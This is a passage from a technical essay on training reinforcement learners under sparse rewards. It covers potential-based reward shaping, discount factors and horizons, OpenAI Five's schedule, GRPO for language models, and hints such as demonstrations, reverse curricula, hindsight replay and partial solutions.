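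The equivalence also means that the two remedies Koenig and Simmons found, penalizing each action and starting with high values, make the same change except at the end of an episode. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, observe that adding a constant c to every reward is the same as using the constant potential c/(γ − 1). With γ = 0.99, subtracting 1 from the reward at each step corresponds to a potential of 100 everywhere, and hence to starting every estimate 100 higher. The exception arises because a potential has to return to zero when the episode ends, while a plain penalty just stops.

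Policy-gradient methods benefit less directly. Canonaco and colleagues show that in the exact policy gradient a potential acts as a baseline, so it can reduce noise but doesn't change the average update. Shaping lowers every return from the starting state by the same Φ(s₀), so the objective on the silent lock stays as flat as before, even if the potential is perfect. An attempt that misses only the tenth digit has the same shaped return, −1, as one that gets the first digit wrong.

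Q-learning, by contrast, updates its estimate for a digit from the next reward alone. If its estimates start at zero and it always picks the digit with the highest estimate, it solves the lock in at most about a hundred attempts. A policy-gradient learner can get a similar benefit only by relying more on nearby rewards than on the full return. It can use a critic that evaluates one step at a time, or a lower discount factor, as in heuristic-guided reinforcement learning.

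### Endings and cut-offs

The cancellation leaves one term at the end of the rollout, γᵀΦ(s_T). *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) points out that the original proof covers tasks that never end or that have a single absorbing state. Most practical training uses episodes that can end in many different states.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives a counterexample with two goals. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a state with potential 0, the shaped rewards for entering them are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the learner prefers the first goal whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1.

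The solution is to set Φ(s_T) = 0 whatever state the episode ends in. The shaping reward on the final move then cancels all the potential the learner has accumulated. Grześ had earlier suggested giving no shaping reward on the last move, but this doesn't work, because the learner can still gain by ending next to a state with a high potential. Φ(s_T) must also be 0 when the designer stops an episode after a fixed number of steps, so a state that normally has a nonzero potential has a potential of zero if the episode stops there.

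If all endings have the same non-zero potential and there is no discounting, the best policy stays the same, because the final potential adds the same amount to every rollout's return. The best policy can change when the potential differs between endings. In a two-agent game that Grześ analyses, the outcomes are worth +10, +9 and −10. A large enough potential on the −10 outcome creates a new equilibrium there, where neither agent gains by changing its behaviour alone.

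Partial credit in the date-sorting task can also be described with a potential, the share of tests that the program passes so far. A program that ends up passing seven of ten tests has earned 0.7 along the way. Potential-based shaping would subtract that 0.7 at the end, but ordinary partial credit leaves it in the total, so it can change the ranking of policies.

Canonaco and colleagues asked how much damage a cut-off does if the designer leaves the potential in place. In tasks where the learner only has to reach a goal, they prove that shaping preserves the ranking of all policies that get there before the cut-off. This is reassuring late in training, but it says nothing about policies that never arrive, which are the ones a beginner has. For tasks in general, they prove that the best policy survives if the episode is long enough. The required length H is

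H > log_γ [(V₁ − V₂) / (Φₘₐₓ + Rₘₐₓ/(1 − γ))]

where V₁ and V₂ are the values of the best and second-best policies. With γ = 0.99, rewards of at most 1, potentials of at most 100 and a gap of 0.1 between the two policies, episodes need at least 757 steps. A smaller gap demands longer episodes, and the designer rarely knows the gap. Setting the last potential to zero is simpler and exact.

### Potentials that change or depend on actions

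A designer may want to improve the potential during training. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the guarantee survives if the potential depends on time as well as on the state:

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

If the potential changes during training, the shaping terms still cancel as long as the value subtracted when the learner leaves a state is the same one added when it entered. If the designer updates the potential in between and subtracts the new value, a remainder is left. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this result to keep improving its potential throughout training. *Length Value Model* (2026) recommends a fixed potential, on the grounds that the standard guarantee no longer applies directly if the potential changes together with the policy. They can both be right, because a changing potential need not change the optimal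 policy, but it does change the rewards the learner is trained on. Müller and Kudenko add that shaping with a changing potential is no longer equivalent to any choice of initial values.

Sometimes a designer has advice about actions, such as "turn left here", and not only about states. The natural extension is

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

When the potential depends on the action, the optimal values of the shaped task are Q*(s, a) − Φ(s, a). The amount subtracted varies by action, so an action with a high potential looks worse than it is. To recover the original best policy, the learner has to add Φ(s, a) back before comparing actions. A later method, policy-invariant explicit shaping, instead removes the advice during training.

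### How much faster learning becomes

In *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) say that practitioners seldom use potential-based shaping and mostly prefer hand-made rewards without a guarantee, and that there was little theory on how much time shaping saves. They assume that the designer has an estimate Ṽ of the optimal value function that is accurate to within a factor β, so that V*(s) never exceeds βṼ(s).

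Their algorithm explores by adding a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. It scales this bonus by the estimate Ṽ, so it explores unpromising states less, and it caps its own estimate of each state's value at βṼ. Suppose the best route from a junction is worth 10, while the cap on everything down the left-hand corridor is 6. After a few visits to the corridor's entrance, the algorithm stops going left, without having to explore the rest of the corridor. Gupta and colleagues prove that the main part of the total loss during learning then depends on the number of states that Ṽ fails to rule out, rather than the total number of states.

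In simulated mazes, the version with both changes usually learned fastest and the version without shaping slowest. The benefit was large when the learner started in the middle of a long corridor with the goal on one side, because the estimate ruled out the other half. It was small in a corridor that led only one way, because there was little to rule out. Moderate errors in the estimate, with β at 1.2 or 1.5, made hardly any difference, but very large errors slowed learning, especially where only a few paths led to the goal.

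These results explain how knowing approximate values can reduce the exploration a learner needs. They are not direct evidence for potential-based shaping, because the algorithm never adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward. Shaping may not give the same benefit, because a potential affects the learner only through the learner's starting values, and other parts of the algorithm can cancel their effect.

Müller and Kudenko demonstrate this with the ideal potential, Φ = V*. Their learner used ordinary Q-learning to cross a 25 by 25 grid. It failed to converge within 100,000 steps when the initial estimates were all 1 or all −1. With initial estimates of 0 it converged quickly, although its performance took much longer to settle. Adjusting the estimates by 0.01 removed this delay.

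Shaping with Φ = V* did not help a learner that started from the wrong estimates, because the best action then earns 0 and the others earn slightly less. If every estimate starts at 1, even the best action earns less than expected, and the learner has to try everything repeatedly. If every estimate starts at −1, the first poor action it tries looks better than the untried ones, and it keeps choosing that action.

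Their remedy is to shift the potential of every non-terminal state by a constant:

Φ_b(s) = Φ(s) + b/(γ − 1), with b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r

where Q₀ is the initial estimate and r is the usual reward per step. By Wiewiora's result, this resets the starting point without changing which states the potential favours. They tested the shift in the grid with a potential based on distance, γ = 0.95 and a reward of 1 at the goal. For each of three initial values, only the matching shift led to the best policy within 250,000 steps.

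The shift worked less reliably when the reward was −1 per step. The formula then lowers the potential by about 20, and since the potential must return to zero at the end, any ending, including a timeout, earns a bonus of about 20. Some runs learned the task very quickly, while others kept returning to the place where an earlier episode had been cut off. The bonus doesn't change the best policy, but the learner received it long before finding the goal.

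Discounting can give a small improvement in potential a negative shaping reward, because the formula discounts the new potential but not the old one. With γ = 0.99, moving from a potential of 50 to one of 50.4 earns 0.99 × 50.4 − 50, or about −0.1. Müller and Kudenko address this with potentials that grow exponentially, so that each improvement is large enough to outweigh the discount.

Jeon, Heim and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, took another way out. They trained a simulated humanoid robot to run, and found learning unstable until they replaced γ by 1 in the shaping reward, while keeping 0.99 in the rest of the algorithm. This gives up the guarantee, as they acknowledge. The cost is easy to calculate, since

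Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The expression in square brackets leaves the best policy unchanged. The remainder gives the robot a reward of one per cent of the potential at every step for being in a good state, which is a weak version of an ordinary shaping reward.

They compared three sets of rewards, with ten training runs for each. The first contained only the task's own rewards, chiefly for moving at the requested speed. The second also rewarded the robot at each step for an upright posture, a certain height and well-aligned joints. The third rewarded improvements in the same quantities. Learning was only marginally faster with the third set, but the results varied less between runs, with a variance of 0.95 compared with 1.91 for the second set and 2.03 for the first.

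The clearest advantage of potential-based shaping was that it was easier to tune. When Jeon and colleagues varied the weight of each shaping term from a tenth to ten times its normal value, the potential-based versions were much less sensitive to the change. With ordinary shaping, a large weight made the robot pursue the shaping terms at the expense of running. Rewarding an upright posture did particular harm, because a runner has to lean into turns. Robots with ordinary shaping also stayed closer to the target height of 0.60 metres, running at an average of 0.596 metres, compared with 0.639 metres for those with potential-based shaping.

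This is the most realistic of the tests, but it doesn't test sparse reward, because the robot earned reward for its speed at every step from the start. It also shows that shaping can change the learned behaviour even when it leaves the best policy unchanged. Without shaping, the robot tended to run with its legs turned inwards, and potentials for the joints corrected this. If every run had reached the optimum, the exact form of shaping would have made no difference to the gait.

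Canonaco and colleagues report more benefit on video games. They took potentials from simplified versions of three Atari games, including Venture, where rewards are sparse. With these potentials, a plain network matched or outperformed the convolutional networks that usually play the games. They departed from the theory wherever it improved results, so the experiment is evidence that potentials are useful but not that the guarantee holds. Overall, the evidence suggests that potentials save the most time when rewards are sparse, the potential is close to V* and the initial values fit it.

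### Potentials and language models

Language models are a new source of potentials. In a robot or game task, a designer can prompt a model to estimate how close a state is to success and reward the change in that estimate. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* adds such a term to a sparse reward for success. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) contrasts this approach with systems such as Text2Reward and Eureka, in which a language model writes the reward function. A reward function written by the model can change the best policy if it misrepresents the task, whereas a bad potential can only delay learning.

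*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) makes the same distinction about its own rewards, which were generated by a language model and are not potential-based. Even a one-time milestone bonus may change which rollouts score highest. A bonus at every step is worse because it may favour staying in the episode over finishing it.

A correct potential-based reward can't help a language model trained with GRPO if the final potential is zero and each rollout is scored by its total reward. All rollouts in a group start from the same prompt, so the shaping changes every total by the same −Φ(s₀), and subtracting the group's average removes it. Eight failed date-sorting programs still have eight advantages of zero, however good the potential is.

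Recent methods therefore relax some part of the theory. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) uses a model's score for the quality of a chain of reasoning as the potential. The shaping rewards over a whole response add up to the score of the finished response, since the bare prompt scores zero. These totals differ within a group only because the final potential isn't zero, and the same leftover term misled the learner in Grześ's example. To argue that the best policy stays the same, the paper changes the original reward for correct answers, so its argument has to depend on that change and not on the cancellation alone.

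*TACO* (2026) trains models to use tools. It rewards the difference in outcome reward between two probes of the model, which has the potential-based form with γ = 1. But the method applies this signal to whole rollouts and normalises it within the group, and a probe only approximates the value of a state. The paper therefore calls the theorem a soundness argument rather than an end-to-end guarantee.

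Progressive point matching, the method of Fu and colleagues, also lets the model keep its potential at the end of an episode, so the guarantee that it leaves the best policy unchanged comes from their separate proof, not from this theorem.

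## Discounting the future more heavily during training

With a good potential function, a learner gets early feedback on its progress, but it may still have to assign credit across the whole task. Lowering the discount factor γ effectively shortens the task for the learner, because distant rewards then count for little. Christiano includes artificially high discount rates (low γ) among the proxies that a designer could anneal away.

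Discounting can also be part of the goal. The maze runner that earns 1 for escaping has a reason to hurry only if γ is below 1, so a designer who wants speed might sensibly discount the objective. Knox therefore distinguishes the problem's discount factor, which determines how the designer ranks policies, from the algorithm's, which is a training setting and never exceeds the problem's. In the deep reinforcement learning papers Knox has seen, the algorithm's factor is at most 0.999 and usually no more than 0.99. A designer can change the algorithm's factor without changing what counts as success, so it can serve as a hint.

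### What a shorter horizon saves

The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is a rough measure of how many steps ahead the learner looks. Many authors call this the effective horizon, but Laidlaw and colleagues use that name for an unrelated measure, so *discount horizon* is clearer. Rewards lose value gradually with delay, and a reward at the discount horizon keeps about 37 per cent of its value. Knox recommends calculating how long a reward takes to lose 90 per cent of its value. The last column of the table gives this time for a car that makes ten decisions a second.

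| γ | Discount horizon | Steps until a reward loses 90% | Time for the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 22 | 2.2 seconds |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 229 | 23 seconds |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 2,301 | nearly 4 minutes |

A shorter horizon makes returns less noisy. Suppose an episode lasts 1,000 steps and each reward contains independent noise with variance 1. The undiscounted return then has a variance of 1,000. The variance of the discounted return is about 1/(1 − γ²), which is 50 for γ = 0.99 and about 5 for γ = 0.9. If an action affects only the next reward, detecting the effect takes roughly 190 times as many rollouts without discounting as with γ = 0.9.

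Discounting also limits how far errors spread. Q-learning estimates the value of one state from its estimate for the next, so it passes errors backwards, multiplying them by γ at each step. If each update adds an error of at most ε, the total error can reach ε/(1 − γ). This is 100ε for γ = 0.99 but only 10ε for γ = 0.9.

The exact gradient of the discounted return weights the action at step t by γᵗ. With γ = 0.99, the thousandth action would get a weight of about 0.00004, so the learner would hardly improve its late decisions. *Taylor Expansion of Discount Factors* notes that practical implementations usually omit this weight. Every action then counts equally, and the learner judges each one by the rewards that follow it within the discount horizon. The result is no longer the exact gradient of the discounted return, but it suits a designer who discounts only to make training easier.

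### Discounting creates no signal

Heavier discounting doesn't help a learner that never receives a reward. With γ = 0.9, opening the silent lock is worth 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, when the learner enters the first digit. Random search still takes about 10 billion tries, and the already tiny gradient gets smaller. Eight failed date-sorting programs all have a return of 0 whatever the discount factor.

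A lower γ is useful when some rewards arrive within the shorter horizon. With γ = 0, the clicking lock becomes ten separate guessing problems, each with its own immediate reward. On the silent lock, a learner with γ = 0 has no reason to prefer one choice over another for any of the first nine digits.

Nearby rewards can also lead the learner the wrong way. Suppose it must choose between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 10 after 30 steps. The later reward is worth

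10 × 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.42 with γ = 0.9

10 × 0.99³⁰ ≈ 7.4 with γ = 0.99

If a learner can take a reward of 1 now or wait 30 steps for a reward of 10, it should take the 1 when γ = 0.9 and wait for the 10 when γ = 0.99. The two options are equal when γ = (1/10)^(1/30), or about 0.926, and the best policy switches abruptly at that point. A designer who raises γ from 0.9 to 0.99 during training will first teach the learner to take the 1. The learner can correct this later only if it still sometimes waits the full 30 steps.

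### Why planning less far ahead can give a better plan

Petrik and Scherrer (2008), in *Biasing Approximate Dynamic Programming with a Lower Discount Factor*, showed that a shorter horizon can improve the final policy, for example in Tetris. They studied methods that compute an approximate value function by repeated updates. The standard error bounds fall as γ falls, but they found these bounds too loose to explain the improvement. They derived tighter bounds for tasks with sporadic rewards, such as Tetris, and these do support a large benefit. The benefit comes from smaller errors in the value estimates and does not depend on finding rewards more often.

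*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) explained the effect as a form of overfitting. The learner in the paper estimates from data how actions change the state, then plans as if these estimates were correct. It plans with a discount factor γ, but the designer judges the resulting plan in the real environment with a higher one.

With γ = 0, the learner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. If there are no ties, only one policy can look optimal, whatever the data. Jiang and colleagues prove that the set of policies that could look optimal never shrinks as γ rises. For γ close enough to 1, it contains at least Aˢ⁻² of the Aˢ possible policies, where A is the number of actions and S the number of states. With two actions and ten states, the set grows from 1 policy to at least 256 out of 1,024. A larger set makes it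 more likely that a poor policy will look best by chance in a small sample.

They also derive a bound on the loss. Let H = 1/(1 − γ) be the discount horizon used for planning, H₀ the true one, and R the largest reward. The bound can then be written as

loss ≤ (H₀ − H)R + 2H²RE

The first term is the bias from ignoring the distant future, and the second is the estimation error. E measures the uncertainty in the estimates. It shrinks as 1/√n when the learner has n samples of each action in each state, and it rises slowly with the number of policies that could look optimal. If E did not depend on H, the bound would be smallest at H = 1/(4E), so four times as much data would justify planning twice as far ahead.

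Jiang and colleagues tested the prediction on 1,000 random tasks with ten states and two actions. With a true discount factor of 0.99, an intermediate γ often gave the best results, and the best γ rose with the amount of data. The bound is too loose to use for choosing γ. If H₀ = 100 and H = 10, its first term alone allows a loss of 90R, even though no policy can earn more than 100R. With a perfectly accurate model, only the bias would remain, and *On Structural Properties of MDPs That Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* examines which features of the rewards and transitions keep it small.

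Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, reached a similar conclusion for temporal-difference methods, which update each value estimate from the next one. If such a method uses γ′ instead of a higher γ, its error signal becomes

r + γ′V(s′) − V(s) = [r + γV(s′) − V(s)] − (γ − γ′)V(s′)

The extra term at the end pushes positive estimates down and negative ones up. This resembles *regularisation*, a penalty on large estimates that discourages a learner from fitting noise. Amit and colleagues proved that the equivalence is exact for several of these methods. In their experiments, the benefit depended strongly on the amount and distribution of the data, and on how quickly the starting point stopped affecting the process.

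These results suggest raising γ during training, because the learner collects more data over time. But the analysis by Jiang and colleagues assumes samples of every action in every state, whereas a learner with a short horizon may never collect data about distant rewards.

### Filling the gap with a guess

Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, proposed replacing the future that a low discount factor ignores with a guess, h(s), at each state's long-term value. Under the Bellman equation, an action is worth r + γV*(s′) on average. This can be split into three parts:

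r + γV*(s′) = r + (1 − λ)γV*(s′) + λγV*(s′)

If h replaces V* in the middle part, the learner faces a new task:

reward: r + (1 − λ)γh(s′)

discount factor: λγ

When λ = 0, the learner relies entirely on the guess and doesn't plan beyond the next state, while λ = 1 gives it the original task. Cheng and colleagues propose raising λ towards 1 as the learner gains experience, which removes the guess and restores the full horizon at the same time.

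In the choice between a reward of 1 now and 10 later, suppose the true γ is 0.99 and λ is 0.909, so the learner trains with a discount factor of 0.9. With h = 0, waiting is worth 0.42, and the learner wrongly takes the 1. With h = V*, waiting is worth the correct 7.4, because V* solves the new Bellman equation for every λ. Even if h is only a tenth of V* everywhere, waiting is worth about 1.12, just enough for the learner to choose correctly.

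The new task is equivalent to potential-based shaping with h as the potential, combined with a lower discount factor. Shaping alone keeps the full horizon, so the learning algorithm still optimizes over all of it, even when the potential is perfect and looking one step ahead would be enough.

Cheng and colleagues prove that the shortfall of any policy π in the original task is exactly the sum of a regret and a bias. Let Ṽ denote values in the new task:

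regret = λ × (Ṽ* − Ṽ^π at the start) + (1 − λ)/(1 − γ) × (average of Ṽ* − Ṽ^π over the states π visits)

bias = (V* − Ṽ* at the start) + γ(1 − λ)/(1 − γ) × (average of h − Ṽ* over the states π reaches next)

The regret is the performance lost by solving the new task imperfectly. It is measured over every state the policy visits, so learning to act well only from the starting states isn't enough. The bias is the performance lost by solving the new task instead of the original one, and it disappears if λ = 1 or h = V*. If h is within ε of V*, the bias is at most ((1 − λγ)/(1 − γ))²ε. The bound is 100ε in the example above, so a much shorter horizon can require a very accurate guess.

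A heuristic value that is too high can be especially harmful because it draws the policy towards states that are not worth reaching. Cheng and colleagues call a heuristic *improvable* if every state s has an action for which the expected value of r + γh(s′) is at least h(s). Such a heuristic never exceeds Ṽ*, so the second part of the bias cannot be positive. The value function of any policy is improvable, even if the policy is poor.

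An improvable heuristic can still mislead if it is too low along the best route. In one of the paper's examples, a chain of ten states, the learner should always move right but can collect a small reward nearby on the left. With λ = 0.5 and no heuristic, it goes left. Using the value function of that short-sighted policy as the heuristic doesn't lead it to the best policy either. The value function of a random policy does, even though the random policy earns less than the short-sighted one from the starting state. Its values rise in the same direction as the optimal ones, which matters more than their size.

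The main test with sparse reward used a simulated robot arm that received −1 per step until its tip was within 0.01 units of a target. The heuristic was mostly −100 times the distance to the target. Soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm, performed poorly on this task with or without potential-based shaping, but with heuristic guidance it quickly reached the best performance.

On four simulated robots with dense rewards, the team learned the heuristic from the returns of 50 earlier policies. The robots generally learned faster, though the gain was minor for one and another may have settled on a worse policy. The method improved results on eight of 16 video games and made little difference on most of the others.

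However, these experiments provide little evidence for raising λ to 1. On the robot arm, the tuned λ stayed at 0.5 throughout training. Since the original γ was 0.9, the arm trained with a discount factor of 0.45, a horizon of less than two steps. λ also stayed constant in two of the four tasks with dense rewards, at 0.95 and 0.99, and rose during training in the other two. Cheng and colleagues chose these settings by the area under the learning curve, which favours fast learning over the best final policy. The results are good evidence that a short horizon and an informative guess speed up learning, but training on the arm never phased them out.

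The team also tried scheduling λ with h = 0, which lowers the discount factor without supplying a guess. This gave no further improvement. In two of the four tasks, the tuning procedure chose a schedule that kept λ near 1 throughout, which barely lowered the discount factor. The original discount factor had already been tuned, so these tests provide little evidence about the effect of lowering one that is too high.

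### How OpenAI Five lengthened its horizon

OpenAI Five, the system that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019, was trained with a discount horizon that grew over time. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and the system acted every 0.133 seconds, or roughly 20,000 times a game. OpenAI (2018) reported raising γ from 0.998 to 0.9997 in an early version, so that the time in which a reward lost half its value grew from 46 seconds to five minutes. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the horizon rose from 60 to 840 seconds over the full training run. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) gives the final γ as about 0.99984.

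There is good evidence that the longer horizon helped a trained agent. Berner and colleagues took an agent trained with a 180-second horizon and continued training it with several different horizons. Longer horizons raised its win rate against the original agent, with diminishing returns, up to the longest they tried, which was between 6 and 12 minutes.

The evidence for starting with a short horizon is weaker. Berner and colleagues did not report a comparison with a run that used a long horizon from the start, and they changed other settings during the same run. They trained a second agent from scratch, raising its horizon only from 180 to 360 seconds, and it won over 98 per cent of its games against the final version of the first. Extending the horizon to 840 seconds was therefore not necessary to reach that level.

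The short horizon worked because the agent also earned rewards for nearby events, such as gaining gold or damaging a tower. With a horizon of 180 seconds, a win 45 minutes away retains about 0.00003 per cent of its value. When Berner and colleagues based the reward only on winning or losing, they set the horizon to one hour, at which the same win retains 47 per cent. The agent learned much more slowly but reached a skill rating of 155, compared with about 100 for a hand-written program. This reward was delayed but not sparse, because an agent that plays against itself wins about half the time.

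### Why language models usually train without discounting

Language model training often uses γ = 1, as in the usual form of GRPO and the shaping term of *TACO*. When the only reward comes at the end, discounting each token would mainly penalise length. With γ = 0.999, a reward 10,000 tokens away keeps less than 0.005 per cent of its value.

In group training, discounting could discourage correct answers. Suppose two of eight date-sorting programs pass, one with 100 tokens and the other with 300. If γ = 0.99 and each program's score is its discounted return from the first token, the two receive about 0.370 and 0.050. The group's average is 0.052, so the longer program has a slightly negative advantage even though it is correct. If all eight programs pass, the update favours the shorter ones.

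Discounting by turn is milder for an agent that works in rounds, such as editing a program and running its tests. With γ = 0.95, a reward at the end of round 20 is discounted to 38 per cent of its full value when counted from round 1. Discounting by turn could reduce noise if the agent earns rewards along the way. Progressive point matching reduces similar noise without a discount factor.

### When discounting becomes the goal

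Knox argues that discounting can cause misalignment when it is part of the objective. People don't generally judge outcomes by an exponential formula, and a discounted return is harder to interpret. If a chess program earns 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, its average undiscounted return is its probability of winning. With discounting, the average also depends on how long the games last. Knox therefore recommends leaving the objective undiscounted in every task that ends, whatever discount factor the algorithm uses.

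In the driving example, with ten decisions a second and γ = 0.99, a penalty of 50 for a crash one minute from now counts as only about 0.12. An immediate gain of 0.2 from speeding would outweigh that penalty even if the crash were certain. A designer who also evaluates the car by its discounted return will not see the problem in the score.

Discounting can also distort partial credit. Nasrin (2026), in *Stochastic Dynamics on Persistence Diagram Space via Reinforcement Learning*, notes that rewards for step-by-step improvement add up to the total improvement only when there is no discounting. Suppose a quick patch makes a program pass six of ten tests now, while a rewrite makes it pass all ten after ten more steps. Without discounting, the patch earns 0.6 and the rewrite earns 1. With γ = 0.9, the rewrite is worth 0.35, so the learner prefers the patch.

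Tasks that never end are harder, because the undiscounted return can be infinite. Discounting keeps it finite, but Knox, drawing on work by Naik and colleagues, points out that it may leave no best policy for a network to learn. One policy may do better from one state and another from a different state, while the network is too limited to represent a policy that does best from both. The designer could rank the policies by scoring them only from certain starting states, but the start hardly matters in a task that continues for ever. To anneal away the discounting in such a task, a designer first needs another objective to anneal towards, such as the average reward per step.

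## Hints that leave the reward alone: demonstrations, partial solutions and easier tasks

Partial credit, shaping and heavier discounting all change what the learner maximises. A designer can instead keep the pass/fail reward and change the learner's attempts by showing it solutions, starting it nearer the goal or giving it easier tasks.

This removes one danger. A date-sorting program that passes nine tests still earns nothing, so the learner cannot come to prefer it to one that passes all ten. But the learner now practises under conditions that it won't meet later. If c stands for the help, the two quantities are

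training: E[R | task, c], averaged over the help the designer gives

true objective: E[R | task, no help]

A policy that does as well as possible under every c, including no help, maximises both. A real learner uses one imperfect network for all conditions, and it may do well with help and badly without it.

### Imitation before reinforcement learning

The most direct help is a set of correct solutions. The designer first trains the learner to imitate them, raising the probability of each action in a solution given the steps before it. For a language model, this is supervised fine-tuning. Imitation needs no reward, so it works even when the learner's pass rate is zero. A small gain in the probability of each token also greatly raises the probability of a long solution.

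Imitation worked at its best in the film-line experiment by Clay and colleagues, where the copies that had practised the line went on to learn it almost perfectly. But a film line has only one correct wording. A model that imitates one of the many correct solutions to a mathematics problem also picks up the style of whoever wrote it.

In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) collected problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts. Reinforcement learning with a pass/fail reward raised its success rate on them from 0.6 to 13.6 per cent. A model fine-tuned on complete human solutions reached only 2.0 per cent, and adding reinforcement learning after fine-tuning made almost no more of the problems solvable than reinforcement learning alone. Qu and colleagues explain that a model that sees the solutions many times memorises them and stops varying its attempts. If fine-tuning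 stops earlier, they say, the model doesn't write reliably in either its own style or the human one.

Solutions from a stronger model can do similar damage. In *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks fell for all three, in one case from 65.8 to 41.5 per cent. They also tried LUFFY, a method that replaces one of the model's own attempts in each group with a correct solution from DeepSeek-R1. LUFFY did slightly better than plain GRPO for one model and left the other two worse than before training. All these models had already been trained extensively, so they had useful behaviour to lose, unlike a beginner such as an untrained robot controller.

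### Starting near the goal

Suppose the designer of the silent lock knows the code, enters the first nine digits and leaves the last one to the learner. The learner is still rewarded only when the lock opens, but now needs only about ten guesses. The designer then enters only eight digits, and the learner, which already knows the last, needs about ten more guesses to find the ninth. Working back to the first digit this way takes about 100 guesses in all, the same as on a lock that clicks after every digit. Moving the start back two digits at a time takes about 500, the same as on a lock that clicks after every second digit.

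This is a *reverse curriculum*. The designer has to know which states are close to the goal and be able to put the learner in them, which is easier in a simulator than in the real world. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) used a simple version to teach a simulated robot arm to lift a box to a target in the air. They recorded a single state in which the gripper already held the box, and started half of the training episodes from it. At first they could not train any policy for the task without this state. They later found that they could drop it if they sometimes put the target on the table, which made the task easier instead of the start.

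### Counting a failure as success at another goal

Hindsight experience replay, the main subject of that paper, relabels failed episodes as successes at a different goal. The policy receives the goal as an input. When an episode ends with the box in the wrong place, the algorithm stores the episode twice, once with its real goal and once with the box's final position as the goal. The second copy is a success, and it contains accurate information about how to move a box to that position.

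Andrychowicz and colleagues first illustrate hindsight replay with a row of n switches. Each action flips one switch, and the learner receives −1 per step until the row matches a target pattern. Forty switches have about a trillion patterns, so a novelty bonus doesn't help. DQN alone solved the task for up to 13 switches, and DQN with hindsight replay solved it for up to 50.

The robot arm had to push a box, slide a puck to a spot out of its reach, and lift a box. It received a reward of 0 when the object was at the target and −1 otherwise. The underlying algorithm, a relative of Q-learning for continuous movements, learned none of the three tasks on its own. Adding a novelty bonus led to some progress, but only on sliding. With hindsight replay, the arm learned all three tasks almost perfectly. The best substitute goals were positions that the object reached later in the same episode. On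 a physical robot, the lifting policy succeeded in two of five trials at first, and in all five after training with noisy estimates of the box's position.

The team then replaced the success reward with several rewards based on the distance between object and target. None of the tasks could be learned with any of them, with or without hindsight replay. The team gives two reasons. Distance is a poor match for the actual criterion, that the object ends up within a fixed radius, and such rewards punish a clumsy push in the wrong direction. In some runs the arm learned not to touch the box. The result is a reason to be wary of simple distance rewards, but it doesn't count against shaping in general, because the team substituted them for the success reward instead of adding them to it. *ARCHER* (2018) later reported a bias in hindsight replay and countered it by giving relabelled successes larger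 rewards than real experience. This version also did better than the original when both used a shaped reward, though it finished lower with that reward than with the others.

Hindsight replay needs an algorithm that can learn from actions chosen for a different goal, which Q-learning can do and ordinary GRPO cannot. It also needs a way to tell which goal an outcome satisfies. This is trivial when the goal is to move a box to a given position, because the box's final position can serve as the new goal. It is harder for programs and derivations. A failed date-sorting program might correctly sort words, but a faulty derivation is rarely the right answer to another useful question.

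### Partial solutions in the prompt

A language model's state is the text so far, so a designer can start the model in any state by supplying the text. Supplying the first half of a reference solution is like supplying the first five digits of the code.

In POPE, short for privileged on-policy exploration, Qu and colleagues gave the model the opening of a human solution to each hard problem. They cut the solution at evenly spaced points and used the shortest opening from which the model succeeded at least once. If no opening worked, they used a random one shorter than a quarter of the solution. They trained on equal numbers of problems with and without the opening, and told the model to build on the opening when it was given. The model learned only from its own continuations and never imitated the human text.

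The table gives success rates on the hard training problems, tested without any opening. Some runs also included easier problems.

| Training problems | Pass@1, plain | Pass@1, POPE | Pass@16, plain | Pass@16, POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard only | 13.6% | 15.5% | 32.9% | 42.5% |
| Hard and 256 easy | 8.2% | 14.3% | 23.8% | 38.9% |
| Hard and 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 14.0% | 25.1% | 36.4% |

When the training set contained only hard problems, the openings raised pass@1 by just two points. They raised pass@16 by more, which suggests that the model learned to solve a wider range of problems. On HMMT, which the model had not trained on, it scored 37.8 per cent with POPE and 31.0 per cent without.

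Plain training did surprisingly well on problems with no successes in 128 attempts, but the untrained model could probably already solve many of them occasionally. It solved 0.57 per cent of later attempts at these problems, and a problem with that pass rate has a 48 per cent chance of producing 128 failures in a row.

### Hints only after failure

A hint can also be too strong. With a pass rate p and a group of g attempts, the probability that the group contains both successes and failures is

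1 − (1 − p)ᵍ − pᵍ

With eight attempts, the chance of getting both successes and failures is 0.8 per cent at p = 0.001, 99 per cent at p = 0.5 and 34 per cent at p = 0.95, where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds. If a hint gives the answer away, nearly every attempt succeeds, and GRPO has as little to learn from as it does when nearly every attempt fails without a hint.

The self-hinting method of Liao and colleagues therefore gives help only when a group needs it:

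1. The model attempts the problem several times without a hint.
2. If any attempt succeeds, training uses that group.
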